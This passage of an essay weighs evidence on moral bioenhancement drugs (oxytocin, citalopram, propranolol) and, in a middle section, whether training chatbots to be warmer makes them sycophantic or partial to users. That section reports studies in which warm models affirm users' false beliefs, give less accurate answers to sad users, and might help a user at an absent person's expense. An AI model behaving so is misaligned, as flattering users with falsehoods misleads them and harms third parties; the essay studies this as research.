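Several experiments found that oxytocin benefited outsiders. The most striking took place in Germany during the refugee crisis. In Marsh, Scheele and colleagues' *Oxytocin-enforced norm compliance reduces xenophobic outgroup rejection* (2017), 183 white participants read about people in need, half of them refugees and half locals, and decided how much to donate to each. According to Neuroscience News' *Oxytocin and Social Norms Reduce Xenophobia*, oxytocin alone increased donations to both groups among people who already viewed refugees favourably, but not among people with negative attitudes to migrants. In a further experiment, the researchers showed participants the average amount their peers had given in each case. With this information and a dose of oxytocin, even people with negative attitudes gave up to 74 per cent more to refugees than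 in the previous round.

That figure overstates the drug's effect, because the comparison with the previous round also includes the effect of seeing what other people gave. The title also suggests a less comforting interpretation. If oxytocin makes people comply more with their peers' norms, the outcome depends on those norms. Marsh and colleagues chose a generous norm, but in a town where nobody gave anything to refugees, a drug that strengthened conformity could make people less generous. The experiment did not test this.

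*Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* cites further exceptions. In one study, oxytocin increased empathy with outsiders in pain, and in another it increased cooperation with both insiders and outsiders when the groups were not competing. *The effects of intranasal oxytocin on black participants' responses to outgroup acceptance* found that people who took oxytocin liked and cooperated with outsiders more after receiving positive feedback from them. The paper attributes the conflict with De Dreu's results to the competition between groups in De Dreu's games, which draws attention to what is threatening about outsiders. Oxytocin may make people respond more strongly to whatever social signals they receive.

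This explanation would account for most of the findings and make oxytocin a clear case of context dependence, meaning that the same intervention can have opposite moral effects in different situations or subjects. But it could be made to fit almost any result afterwards, since nearly every experiment contains some signal that might count as friendly or hostile. To test it properly, researchers would have to predict which signals will make people kinder and which will make them less kind.

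Oxytocin's effects also vary between people. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men’s generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which the drug increased donations among adults who had suffered more adversity as children.

*Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism* (Cherki, Winter and colleagues, 2024) included women, whom most earlier studies of oxytocin and group conflict had left out. The 204 participants, half of them women, played 30 rounds of a contest between teams of two. In each round, every player received 2 units and either kept them or invested them for the team. If one team had more investors than the other, each of its members won 5 units. Investing meant taking a personal risk to help one's team win, so if oxytocin increases favouritism towards one's own group, it should have made people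 invest more often. Oxytocin had no significant effect overall. It made no difference to how often men invested, and women who took it invested less often than women on the placebo. The researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance and had chosen the sample size for a different experiment, so the result for women needs repeating. The lack of any increase in men is a bigger problem for the theory that oxytocin promotes favouritism towards one's own group, because that theory came from experiments on men.

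### The replication record

By the mid-2010s, researchers had begun to doubt whether oxytocin increased trust at all. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu acknowledged contrary evidence from two research groups. A 2015 review by Nave and colleagues concluded that the research had not established a reliable link between oxytocin and trust. A year later, Lane and colleagues described the null results that their own laboratory had left unpublished. If other laboratories also left null results unpublished, the published studies overstated the drug's effects.

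Small samples make this worse. An experiment with few participants will often miss a modest effect, and when it does find one, it tends to overestimate its size, because only a large difference can be distinguished from chance variation. If journals publish mainly positive results, readers see a series of impressive effects that may be mostly luck. Researchers can add to the problem by forming a hypothesis after seeing the data and presenting it as a prediction. This is easy to do in oxytocin research, where many differences between groups, settings and personalities could be used to explain a result.

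In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including Ernst Fehr, one of the original Zurich researchers, published a preregistered replication of the trust game. *Oxytocin and Trust*, their account of the work, answers "no" to the question of whether oxytocin increases trust across all people and situations. They saw a possible effect among men who had scored low on a trust questionnaire two weeks earlier, but only when the players were completely anonymous to one another. In *What makes us trust another person?*, Declerck and colleagues conceded that nobody understood how, why and when oxytocin works well enough to predict its effects.

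A subgroup effect that appears in a failed replication should arouse suspicion, so Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2026), again including Declerck and Fehr, tested this one as a prediction. In *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, they registered the hypothesis, recruited 359 men with low trust scores and had them play anonymously. Those who took oxytocin entrusted about 15 per cent more money to their partners than those who took the placebo. Adding 219 men from an earlier study raised the figure to 16.9 per cent. The 15 per cent figure is safer because the older data appear to come from the experiment that suggested the hypothesis. The combined analysis also covers only two samples, so it cannot settle what the whole literature shows.

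The new result renews support for part of the 2005 finding. It is the best evidence so far that a dose of oxytocin can change how people treat a stranger, but it applies only to distrustful men, and the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* says it is evidence against a general effect. Researchers don't know the mechanism. Fehr suggests that the drug may make people expect more cooperation, an effect the 2005 experiment did not find, or make them less afraid of being cheated, as the 2005 researchers had proposed. A man who trusts strangers too little may benefit from trusting them more, and so may the strangers. But the experiment measured trust, and becoming more trusting does not necessarily make a man fairer or kinder.

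The parochial effect has not yet passed a large, registered test like the one that found the trust effect in only one subgroup. De Dreu's experiments had placebo groups and concealed who had received the drug, and several other laboratories have reported related results, but Cherki and colleagues call the findings on relations between groups inconsistent. Oxytocin may increase favouritism towards insiders in some competitive settings. The evidence that it increases hostility to outsiders is weaker still.

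### The parochial objection

Philosophers used these experiments to object to oxytocin as a moral enhancer, but their argument does not depend on any single experiment. Its premises are as follows.

1. A drug morally enhances someone only if it makes their motives or conduct better overall.
2. Whether greater concern for others is an improvement depends on how it is distributed as well as on how much of it there is.
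3. Oxytocin increases concern for insiders without a matching increase for outsiders.
4. In many important choices, that change in distribution makes conduct worse.
5. In those choices, therefore, oxytocin is not a moral enhancer, even though it increases concern.

Some invented numbers illustrate the second premise by showing how outsiders can lose when someone merely becomes fonder of his friends. Suppose a man gives a benefit to himself a weight of 1, the same benefit to an insider 0.5, and the same benefit to an outsider 0.4. A drug then raises his weight for insiders to 0.8 and leaves his weight for outsiders unchanged, which is the pattern the 2022 review describes.

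| Choice | Before the drug | After the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 6 to give an insider 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5, less than 6, so he keeps his money | 0.8 × 10 = 8, more than 6, so he pays |
| Give 7 to an insider or 10 to an outsider | 3.5 against 4, so he helps the outsider | 5.6 against 4, so he helps the insider |
| Gain 5 for an insider at a cost of 8 to an outsider | 2.5 − 3.2 = −0.7, so he refrains | 4 − 3.2 = 0.8, so he goes ahead |

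When he pays for the help himself, the drug makes him more generous and nobody else suffers. When he has to choose whom to help, the outsider loses 10 so that the insider can gain 7. In the last case he harms an outsider whom he would previously have left alone, although he cares about that outsider as much as before. So finding no increase in hostility does not show that outsiders are safe. The arithmetic also offers one way to reconcile De Dreu's finding of defensive aggression with the review's conclusion that concern for outsiders does not change.

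The fourth premise is the most open to philosophical dispute. Most people think that parents may care more about their own children than about other people's, and Levy and colleagues accept that stronger family bonds could be good for children's moral development. They also argue that favouritism towards one's own group, however harmless it looks, contributes to genocide and terrorism as well as to everyday inequalities of wealth, health and power. The objection is consistent with some partiality being good. It requires only that some partiality is harmful and that there is some reason to think the drug would increase that kind.

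Evidence that oxytocin increases favouritism towards one's own group is especially damaging to Persson and Savulescu's case, because a drug that strengthened existing attachments would worsen the narrowness of concern they hoped to correct.

### If the parochial effect is uncertain

Levy and colleagues made their doubts about oxytocin conditional on its effects proving "replicable and robust". The parochial effect does not clearly meet that condition, so critics can no longer treat the third premise as established. They can still argue that oxytocin could make people more partial, but this is a weaker objection.

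Most of the evidence that oxytocin makes people kinder came from the same kinds of experiment as the evidence that it makes them favour their own group, with similar doses and similar weaknesses. Anyone who dismisses De Dreu's findings because of the field's poor record should therefore doubt the favourable findings too. The only effect that has passed a large registered test is the one on distrustful men, and it is an effect on trust rather than kindness. Terbeck and Francis (2018), in *The Experimental Psychology of Moral Enhancement*, add that a drug that changes a group's average in a laboratory need not change every member of the group, or work the same way outside the laboratory.

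Uncertainty also matters more when many people take a drug. Levy and colleagues note that researchers have linked the combined contraceptive pill, which more than 100 million women use, to higher levels of oxytocin. They argue that even small moral effects could add up across so many users. Studies that gave oxytocin nasal sprays mostly to men are poor evidence about how the pill affects women, so the possibility warrants research but not alarm.

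The second premise does not depend on the data, because it is a claim about what counts as an improvement. It also implies that a trial of any proposed enhancer should measure more than whether people became warmer or gave more. The trial also has to record who received the help and what happened to everyone else, and to include choices in which insiders and outsiders compete. The same requirement would apply to training an AI model to be warmer.

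### One drug or all moral enhancement

Defenders of moral enhancement can accept the whole argument and reply that it counts only against oxytocin. The third premise is about that drug, so it does not follow that every intervention would distribute concern badly. Weakening racial aversion, as Douglas proposed, would remove a source of partiality rather than strengthen an attachment. A stronger sense of justice, which Persson and Savulescu also wanted, might restrain favouritism.

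Levy and colleagues suggest in oxytocin's defence that greater concern for insiders is less of a problem if someone regards all of humanity as her group. People's sense of who belongs seems adjustable. Levy and colleagues cite an experiment by Simon Laham in which people excluded more individuals from moral concern when asked whom to exclude than when asked whom to include. But a person who already counts everyone as an insider has much less need of a moral enhancer, and for everyone else the difficult task would be widening the group, which something other than oxytocin would have to do. Marsh's experiment fits this pattern, since oxytocin led people with negative attitudes to migrants to give more only when they also saw what their peers had given.

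Earp, Douglas and Savulescu concede more of the objection. They argue that turning a single moral feeling up or down is "at best a highly unreliable means" of making someone morally better, because every such feeling is sometimes inappropriate. A grief counsellor who feels too much empathy may burn out, and people often give more to one child they can picture than to a hospital that would save many. Earp and colleagues would rather improve a person's control over empathy, so that she can recognise when it is appropriate and feel it or hold it back accordingly.

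The reply succeeds logically, because the evidence on oxytocin cannot show that moral enhancement is impossible or that every form of it would lead people to favour their own group. But accepting it means giving up the original proposal's appeal, which was that a safe and familiar hormone might make people better by making them feel more. Flexible control over one's feelings is much harder to produce with a drug, and nothing in the oxytocin experiments suggests that a nasal spray can provide it.

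## Whether a kinder model becomes a partial one

Critics of using oxytocin for moral enhancement objected that it might increase concern for some people but not for others. A chatbot has no family or nation to favor, but it always has a user, and the examples that teach it kindness usually show it being kind to that user. This kindness could make it less truthful, or less considerate of people outside the conversation.

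Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to divide his late mother's savings with his sister. If the model agrees with his mistaken belief that the law gives him everything, it is sycophantic. If it explains accurately how to hide the money from her, it favours the user at someone else's expense. If it takes the sister's claim more or less seriously depending on the family's nationality, it is biased towards a social group. A model can have any of these faults without the others. It may help the man cheat without telling him anything false, and its sycophancy may not benefit him, since he could lose in court.

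### The warmth experiments

The main evidence on sycophancy comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite every ChatGPT response in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the results: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. The training was therefore meant to change only the models' manner.

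The researchers tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions.

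| Content of the user's message | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These averages come from several separate analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. The paper's abstract reports error rates 10 to 30 points higher, which fits the worse combinations of model, task and message better than a plain question. Warm models were also about 40 per cent more likely to affirm a user's false belief. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model said he had killed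 himself in Berlin, while the warm one said that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents support the idea.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned this pattern from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to protect a relationship. To test whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, they trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

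Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, objected that the experiment needed a neutral control: models trained on the same kind of conversations with no change of tone. They ran one on three models with about 8 billion parameters each. Neutral training often did as much damage as warm training. One model's score on mathematical word problems fell from 82 per cent to 55 after neutral training and to 59 after warm training. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatch between casual conversations and test questions.

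Their objection is stronger for small models than for large ones. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models were all larger and lost little or no accuracy, although they had trained on the same conversations as the warm ones. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, so their models had more opportunity to lose other abilities.

Their second experiment weakens the claim in their title. When they trained the models on questions that resembled the tests, warm training reduced accuracy only slightly on most tasks. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, honesty fell in all three models, from 50 to 27 per cent, from 31 to 22 and from 68 to 55. They also trained the models on the same questions with the tone matched to the subject, reserving warmth for emotional support. Honesty then fell less in two models and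 rose in the third. Their sycophancy test could hardly have detected any harm from warmth, because the untrained models already gave the sycophantic answer about 95 per cent of the time.

Warmth training can therefore make a model more sycophantic, but not every way of making it kinder does. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that models told to play more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine of thirteen cases. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steering two models towards sceptical characters reduced sycophancy, but steering them towards agreeable ones did not produce a matching increase.

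Some measures also count good manners as sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model take comments telling people they had behaved badly and rewrite them to acknowledge the other person's view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, yet common measures of "social sycophancy" scored the new versions as much more sycophantic. This criticism does not affect Ibrahim and colleagues' main results, which count wrong answers, but it suggests that developers can separate kindness from deference. Isley and colleagues partly did so by having models settle on their own judgement before writing a receptive reply.

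Demanding accuracy also has a drawback. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with an instruction to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in every model, but all of them failed more often to reassure users who deserved reassurance.

### Favour to the user

There is much less evidence that kinder models favour their users at other people's expense. Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that warm models were more likely to wrongly affirm users who asked for personal advice. If the advice concerns a quarrel, this could easily harm the other person, but counting affirmations does not measure that harm.

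*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) shows how the harm might occur. In discussions of users' conflicts with other people, a sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often than a non-sycophantic model did, and much less often prompted the user to consider that person's perspective. The study compared levels of sycophancy, so it supports a link from kindness to partiality only where kindness has made a model sycophantic.

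Models can also side with whoever tells the story. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) compared first-person and third-person accounts of similar ambiguous situations. The models adopted the narrator's interpretation in 13 of 36 first-person cases and 7 of 36 third-person ones. The sample is small, and nobody had edited the models to be kinder. Such an edit might strengthen the tendency.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that many unedited models change their moral judgements less than people do when a case involves a relative instead of a stranger, so they do not simply copy human favouritism.

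### Generosity in economic games

The nearest counterpart to the drug experiments is the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, who has no say. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, had Llama 3.1-8B play it with up to $20 to give. In some versions the model could also take money. Ma varied the age and sex of the character the model played, and whether that character would later meet the other player, who was a stranger.

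In 571 of 1,000 unsteered trials, the model passed a check on its arithmetic. It gave half in 65 per cent of those trials and nothing in the rest. The odds of it giving anything were 2.26 times as high when it would later meet the stranger. The model thus favoured people with whom it had some connection, though in a person, fear of an awkward meeting would explain the same behaviour.

Ma's steering vector captured the difference between playing a woman and playing a man, not kindness. Ma added only the part of it that pointed towards giving. Ma then measured how much the character's sex affected the odds of giving for each of 1,891 combinations of layer and steering strength. The effect was statistically significant in 320 combinations, and in 315 of those the model was more likely to give when playing a woman, even when the steering was meant to have the opposite effect. Steering strength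 had almost no correlation with the result.

Ma concludes that steering can substantially change how such variables influence decisions, but the figures for gender are also close to what one would expect if steering had not changed its influence. Without steering, the estimated effect of playing a woman was 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.19. If that estimate were exactly right, about a fifth of repeat experiments without steering would reach significance, nearly all in the same direction. In Ma's experiments with steering, 17 per cent reached significance.

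Two other studies come closer to giving a model the equivalent of a drug for generosity. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a vector from the difference between generous and selfish play in the same Llama model. The model gave steadily more as steering strength increased, and the effect carried over to other games. In a trust game, its average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent of its money, a much larger change than oxytocin produced in the Zurich trust game. Changing features linked to emotional words had little effect on giving, which suggests that a warm tone and generosity depend on partly different features.

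In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) used an altruism vector to raise Qwen 2.5-7B's average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Strong steering in the opposite direction also increased its offers. With a forgiveness vector, the model used more forgiving language but made less forgiving choices in several games, so a model's tone is a poor guide to how it treats people.

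The recipients in both studies were anonymous strangers, and they received more. This is some evidence against the idea that every edit for kindness narrows a model's concern. But the model was giving away its own imaginary money, and no user stood to gain if the stranger lost.

### Bias towards a social group

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested group bias in fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight copies of a model formed two groups with arbitrary names and spent ten rounds dividing points among themselves. Each copy then divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other.

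When copies of GPT-4.1 mini could not keep any points, the group's name alone led them to give their own side 6.2 more points than the other. When they could keep points, the gap fell to 1.8, but the experience of ten rounds added another 3.8. Chen also gave the OpenAI models artificial histories. Favouritism almost disappeared if the history showed their group sharing equally, and reversed if it showed their group favouring the other side. Chen concludes that the models conform to the behaviour they have observed. Marsh's experiment on donations to refugees raised the possibility that people who took oxytocin do the same.

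Some newer models showed almost no bias. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the points evenly after ordinary rounds, although Astra responded strongly to an artificial history of favouritism. An even split in a simple game may not predict how a model advises a user in a real dispute.

Group bias can also distort a model's beliefs. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models characters to play and showed them wrong answers from other characters. The models accepted these answers more often when they came from characters similar to their own. Removing the character descriptions nearly eliminated the gap, and telling the models to judge only the arguments reduced it.

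Editing the bias out of the model itself is harder. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, studied four older models that continued sentences about "we" more positively than sentences about "they". The researchers found that warmth towards insiders and negativity towards outsiders depended on only partly overlapping connections inside the models. Fine-tuning changed which connections mattered. Replacing the activations carried by the most important connections reduced the bias but substantially damaged the models' general language ability.

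These experiments show that models can have group biases and that some interventions change them. None made a model kinder and then measured whether its group bias had increased, so they do not show that edits for kindness increase group bias.

### A test of partiality

Researchers could settle the matter by measuring how an edit affects both the user and an absent stranger. The test would have four steps.

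1. Write several hundred cases in which two people's interests conflict, and present each case twice, with each person as the user once.
2. Give every case to the original model and to a copy edited for kindness.
3. Summarise the action each response recommends in plain words, without its tone, and have judges who do not know which person was the user score how well each would fare, from 0 to 100.
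4. Subtract the change in the stranger's average score from the change in the user's.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the edit raises the user's score from 50 to 62 and lowers the stranger's from 50 to 44. The user gains 12 and the stranger loses 6, so partiality increases by 12 − (−6) = 18. It would also increase by 18 if the user gained 18 and the stranger's score stayed the same, so researchers should report both changes as well as the difference.

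| Effect of the edit | User | Stranger | Increase in partiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the user at the stranger's expense | 50 to 62 | 50 to 44 | 18 |
| Helps only the user | 50 to 62 | 50 to 50 | 12 |
| Helps both equally | 50 to 62 | 50 to 62 | 0 |
| Harms both, but the stranger more | 50 to 44 | 50 to 26 | 18 |

The last row might describe a sycophantic model that encourages a user's ruinous lawsuit. It has the same partiality score as the first row, but the user is worse off.

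The test also needs the controls from the warmth experiments. If neutral fine-tuning alone increased partiality by 5 points, only 13 of the 18 points would be due to kindness. Conversations should run for several turns, because 94 per cent of the sycophantic failures in *FIGS* came after the first reply. To measure group bias, researchers could repeat the cases with one stranger from the user's social group and one from outside it.

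A related measure already exists for companion chatbots. In *Love for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) built software that deliberately gives familiar users extra attention, then compared its responses to a familiar user and a stranger who asked the same questions. The software guarantees every user a minimum level of service, and only the attention above that level depends on the relationship. Cochinescu's strangers are other users, but developers could set a similar minimum for absent people whom a user might wrong. An edit would fail if it lowered their score below the original model's, however much it helped the user.

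### How far the parochial objection carries over

Two premises of the parochial objection apply to models with little change. One is that an edit is a moral improvement only if it makes a model's conduct better overall, and the other is that this depends partly on who benefits. The premise that oxytocin increases concern only for insiders has no established counterpart in models. Warmth training has made models agree with users even when this makes their answers less accurate, but there is only indirect evidence that it makes them sacrifice other people's interests. Generosity vectors, meanwhile, have increased gifts to strangers.

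The objection therefore still holds if critics replace concern for insiders with deference to the user. They can then conclude that warmth training is not a moral improvement where it makes a model confirm dangerous mistakes. This version has better experimental support than the original objection to oxytocin, at least for some models and training methods. The effect was also largest when users expressed sadness, which is troubling because developers most want a model to be kind to those users.

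If the test showed partiality, some of it might still be acceptable. People expect an assistant to work for its user, much as they expect a lawyer to work for a client, and no one has grounds for complaint if the user gains and nobody else loses.

Partiality towards users would also differ from partiality towards a nation, because the same person can be the user in one conversation and the absent stranger in another. With the invented scores, someone who was in each position once would gain 12 and lose 6, for a net gain of 6. But one conversation can affect several absent people. If it affected three, they would lose 18 in total, which is more than the user's gain of 12. People who never use a chatbot would have no gains as users to offset their losses.

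## Serotonin drugs and propranolol

Oxytocin's effects seemed to vary with the setting and the person who took it, and experiments on two other kinds of drug show this dependence on context more clearly. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, or SSRIs, are antidepressants that make the signalling chemical serotonin act for longer between brain cells. Propranolol is a beta-blocker, a heart drug that blocks some of the effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline. Both have changed people's moral judgements in the laboratory, but it is hard to say whether either change was for the better.

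### Citalopram and punishment

In 2010 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her colleagues gave healthy volunteers (24, according to a summary by the medical journal NEJM) single doses of the SSRI citalopram, of atomoxetine, which acts on noradrenaline, and of a placebo. The volunteers took each on a separate occasion, without being told which it was. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) describes the results.

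The volunteers judged dilemmas about harming one person to save many. In a well-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five workers. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch that diverts it towards a single worker. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Either act would kill one person to save five, but people are much less willing to approve of the push. Citalopram made the volunteers less likely to endorse the harm, but only when it was as direct and vivid as the push.

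They also played the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Responders typically reject offers of less than about 30 per cent. Those who had taken citalopram rejected fewer.

The same change in motive can explain both results. Suppose the proposer has £10 and offers £2. Rejecting the offer costs the responder £2 and the proposer £8, so it punishes the proposer by hurting him. Someone who has become more reluctant to hurt people will also be more reluctant to punish them. The volunteers apparently accepted offers they saw as unfair, since Siegel and Crockett report that their judgements of fairness did not change, whereas Levy and colleagues had suggested that SSRIs might make people easier to exploit by changing what they count as unfair.

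Accepting an unfair offer looks generous in a single round, since both players leave with something. Over many rounds, it teaches proposers that unfair offers succeed. Levy and colleagues argue that fair institutions and social trust plausibly depend on punishment, and that a judge or juror who could not bear to harm anyone would do the job badly. The same reluctance might be welcome in a doctor or social worker.

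Citalopram's effect also depended on the volunteers' empathy. Nearly all of the effect came from volunteers who scored high on an empathy questionnaire, as the moral judgements of low scorers hardly changed. An advocate of moral enhancement would want the opposite, because the people who most need to become averse to harming others are presumably those who feel little empathy. The finding is shaky, though, because each group contained only about a dozen people if the groups were equal in size.

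Other experiments leave it unclear how much of the drop in punishment is due to serotonin itself. Lowering volunteers' serotonin made them reject more unfair offers, as expected. But in *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers*, Cerit, Schuur and colleagues (2015) tried to raise serotonin for longer by giving people 2.8 grams a day of tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin. After six days, they found no significant effect in 47 volunteers, and the trend was in the opposite direction from the one expected.

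Other kinds of drugs can also make people punish less. In *Limbic Justice*, volunteers who had taken the sedative oxazepam rejected 19 per cent of unfair offers, compared with 37.6 per cent on placebo, and they too rated the offers as no fairer. The study had only 35 participants, and the difference became borderline once the researchers adjusted for sex. *Psilocybin and MDMA reduce costly punishment in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) reports a similar effect for psychedelics, but everyone in the psilocybin experiment knew they were taking it, and the researchers compared their choices with those they had made at a drug-free visit. A sedative is not a moral enhancer merely because sedated people put up with more. They could reject fewer offers out of kindness, calm or indifference, and researchers cannot tell which from the game.

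### The price of an electric shock

Crockett and other colleagues later used real pain instead of imagined deaths. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, they gave each volunteer electric shocks to the wrist until they found a level that was mildly painful but tolerable. The volunteer then made 172 choices between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. The money always went to the volunteer, but in half of the choices the shocks went to an anonymous stranger. At the end, the computer picked one choice and carried it out.

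In one experiment, 43 people took 30 milligrams of citalopram and 46 took a placebo. In the other, 43 took 150 milligrams of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and 43 took a placebo.

The researchers described each person's choices with a formula. Leaving out an adjustment for the extra weight people give to losses, it is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is the weight the person gives to harm, from 0 to 1. The person tends to take the extra money when ΔV is positive. If the money is in pounds, the lowest price he will accept per shock is κ/(1 − κ). Someone with a κ of 0.306 has a price of 44p, so he will take £5 to give a stranger ten shocks: 0.694 × 5 − 0.306 × 10 = 0.41. Someone with a κ of 0.422 has a price of 73p and will refuse: 0.578 × 5 − 0.422 × 10 = −1.33.

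Those two prices are the averages that volunteers on the placebo and on citalopram put on a shock to a stranger. The price of a shock to oneself also rose, from 35p to 60p. The paper says that citalopram "nearly doubled" these prices, which somewhat overstates rises of 66 per cent for the stranger and 71 per cent for oneself. Its test statistics imply that the weight given to a stranger's pain rose by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Over the whole session, volunteers on citalopram chose 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves.

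This experiment answers one doubt about the earlier one. Moral dilemmas usually ask whether it is permissible to act, so a drug that only made people hesitant would make them refuse more often. In this experiment, half of the choices required a key press to increase the shocks and half required one to reduce them, so hesitancy could not explain the results.

But citalopram increased people's aversion to pain by about as much whether they or a stranger would feel it, so it did not make them more altruistic. Someone with this change might be less willing to hurt a stranger for money, or to donate bone marrow, which can hurt the donor.

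Levodopa had a different effect. People on the placebo demanded about 10p more per shock to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. The researchers did not detect this difference in people on levodopa, who chose about ten more shocks for the stranger over the session. The evidence is weaker than for citalopram (p = 0.040), and a direct test did not establish that the two drugs affected this preference for sparing strangers differently (p = 0.152).

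Most people would call levodopa's effect a change for the worse, because it seems more acceptable to profit from one's own pain than from someone else's. The effect is less objectionable under a theory that gives everyone's pain equal weight, since the levodopa group came closer to treating the stranger's pain like their own. Raising dopamine also doesn't always make people more selfish. Gross and colleagues gave 154 people methylphenidate, atomoxetine or a placebo and studied whether they would help someone at risk to themselves. Methylphenidate, a stimulant that also raises dopamine, led to more helping.

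### Propranolol, bias and moral judgement

Douglas's first example of a bad motive was aversion to a racial group, and one experiment suggested that propranolol, a cheap and familiar drug, might weaken it. Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2012), in *Propranolol reduces implicit negative racial bias*, gave 18 white volunteers 40 milligrams of propranolol and another 18 a placebo. About two hours later, the volunteers took a version of the Implicit Association Test that paired black and white faces with positive and negative words. Bias scores averaged 1.02 on the placebo and 0.26 on propranolol, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large.

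According to the paper's summary, propranolol "abolished" the bias. But with so few people and such varied scores, the true average score on the drug could plausibly have been anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. Some of the reaction times also fit poorly with the idea that prejudice simply faded. People on the placebo responded 163 milliseconds faster when the pairings matched the prejudice than when they did not, compared with 32 milliseconds faster for people on propranolol. About two-thirds of the reduction came from slower responses to matching pairings, and the rest from faster responses to the others. Neither change was statistically significant by itself.

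Chris Chambers, a psychologist at Cardiff University, told the Science Media Centre that propranolol might have altered automatic responses in general, or worked only by slowing the heart. Terbeck and colleagues proposed testing the second explanation by repeating the experiment with nadolol, a beta-blocker that acts mainly outside the brain.

Propranolol did not change how warmly the volunteers said they felt towards black people. The researchers expected this, because they think emotion plays a larger part in implicit bias than in explicit prejudice. But it limits the moral significance of the result, because by their own account implicit measures best predict subtle and spontaneous behaviour, while explicit measures predict deliberate behaviour. In a follow-up, *β-Adrenoceptor blockade modulates fusiform gyrus activity to black versus white faces* (2015), Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues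 gave 40 white volunteers the same dose or a placebo and scanned their brains. The drug changed activity in a region that helps people recognise faces and sort others into social categories. A change in how the brain responds to photographs is still weak evidence of a change in how someone treats other people.

Propranolol also affected answers to moral dilemmas. Terbeck and Francis describe a 2013 experiment in which volunteers took a single dose of the drug or a placebo and then judged 20 dilemmas. Compared with the placebo group, those on propranolol found direct, personal harms less acceptable, even when the harm would save more people, but judged impersonal cases no differently. This surprised the researchers, because an influential theory holds that emotion stops people from approving of such personal harms, so a drug that dampened emotion should have made them approve more. They suggested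 that propranolol had instead reduced aggression.

In experiments, propranolol reduced racial bias and also made people less willing to sacrifice one person to save five. A utilitarian will welcome the first effect but regret the second, while someone who thinks it wrong to use a person as a means may welcome both. They could therefore disagree about whether the drug is a moral enhancer even if they agreed on all the experimental results.

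Levy and colleagues also describe an effect on memory. In two studies, people on propranolol were more likely to deny having seen a word before. If witnesses became similarly cautious, they would identify fewer suspects, which would protect some innocent people and let some guilty ones go. Mistaken witnesses are a real danger, and the paper cites a finding that eyewitness testimony contributed to 90 per cent of convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. But that figure covers only wrongful convictions, so it is no guide to how many correct identifications would be lost. Levy and colleagues also point out that a drug that reduces bias by reducing fear may do harm wherever fear is useful.

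### From a test score to better conduct

In *Moral bioenhancement*, Crockett (2014) warned philosophers against reading too much into such experiments, including her own. The bioethicist David DeGrazia had cited one of these experiments as evidence that SSRIs could be "a means to being less inclined to assault people". Crockett replied that laboratory studies usually rely on highly simplified models, each measuring only one part of moral thinking.

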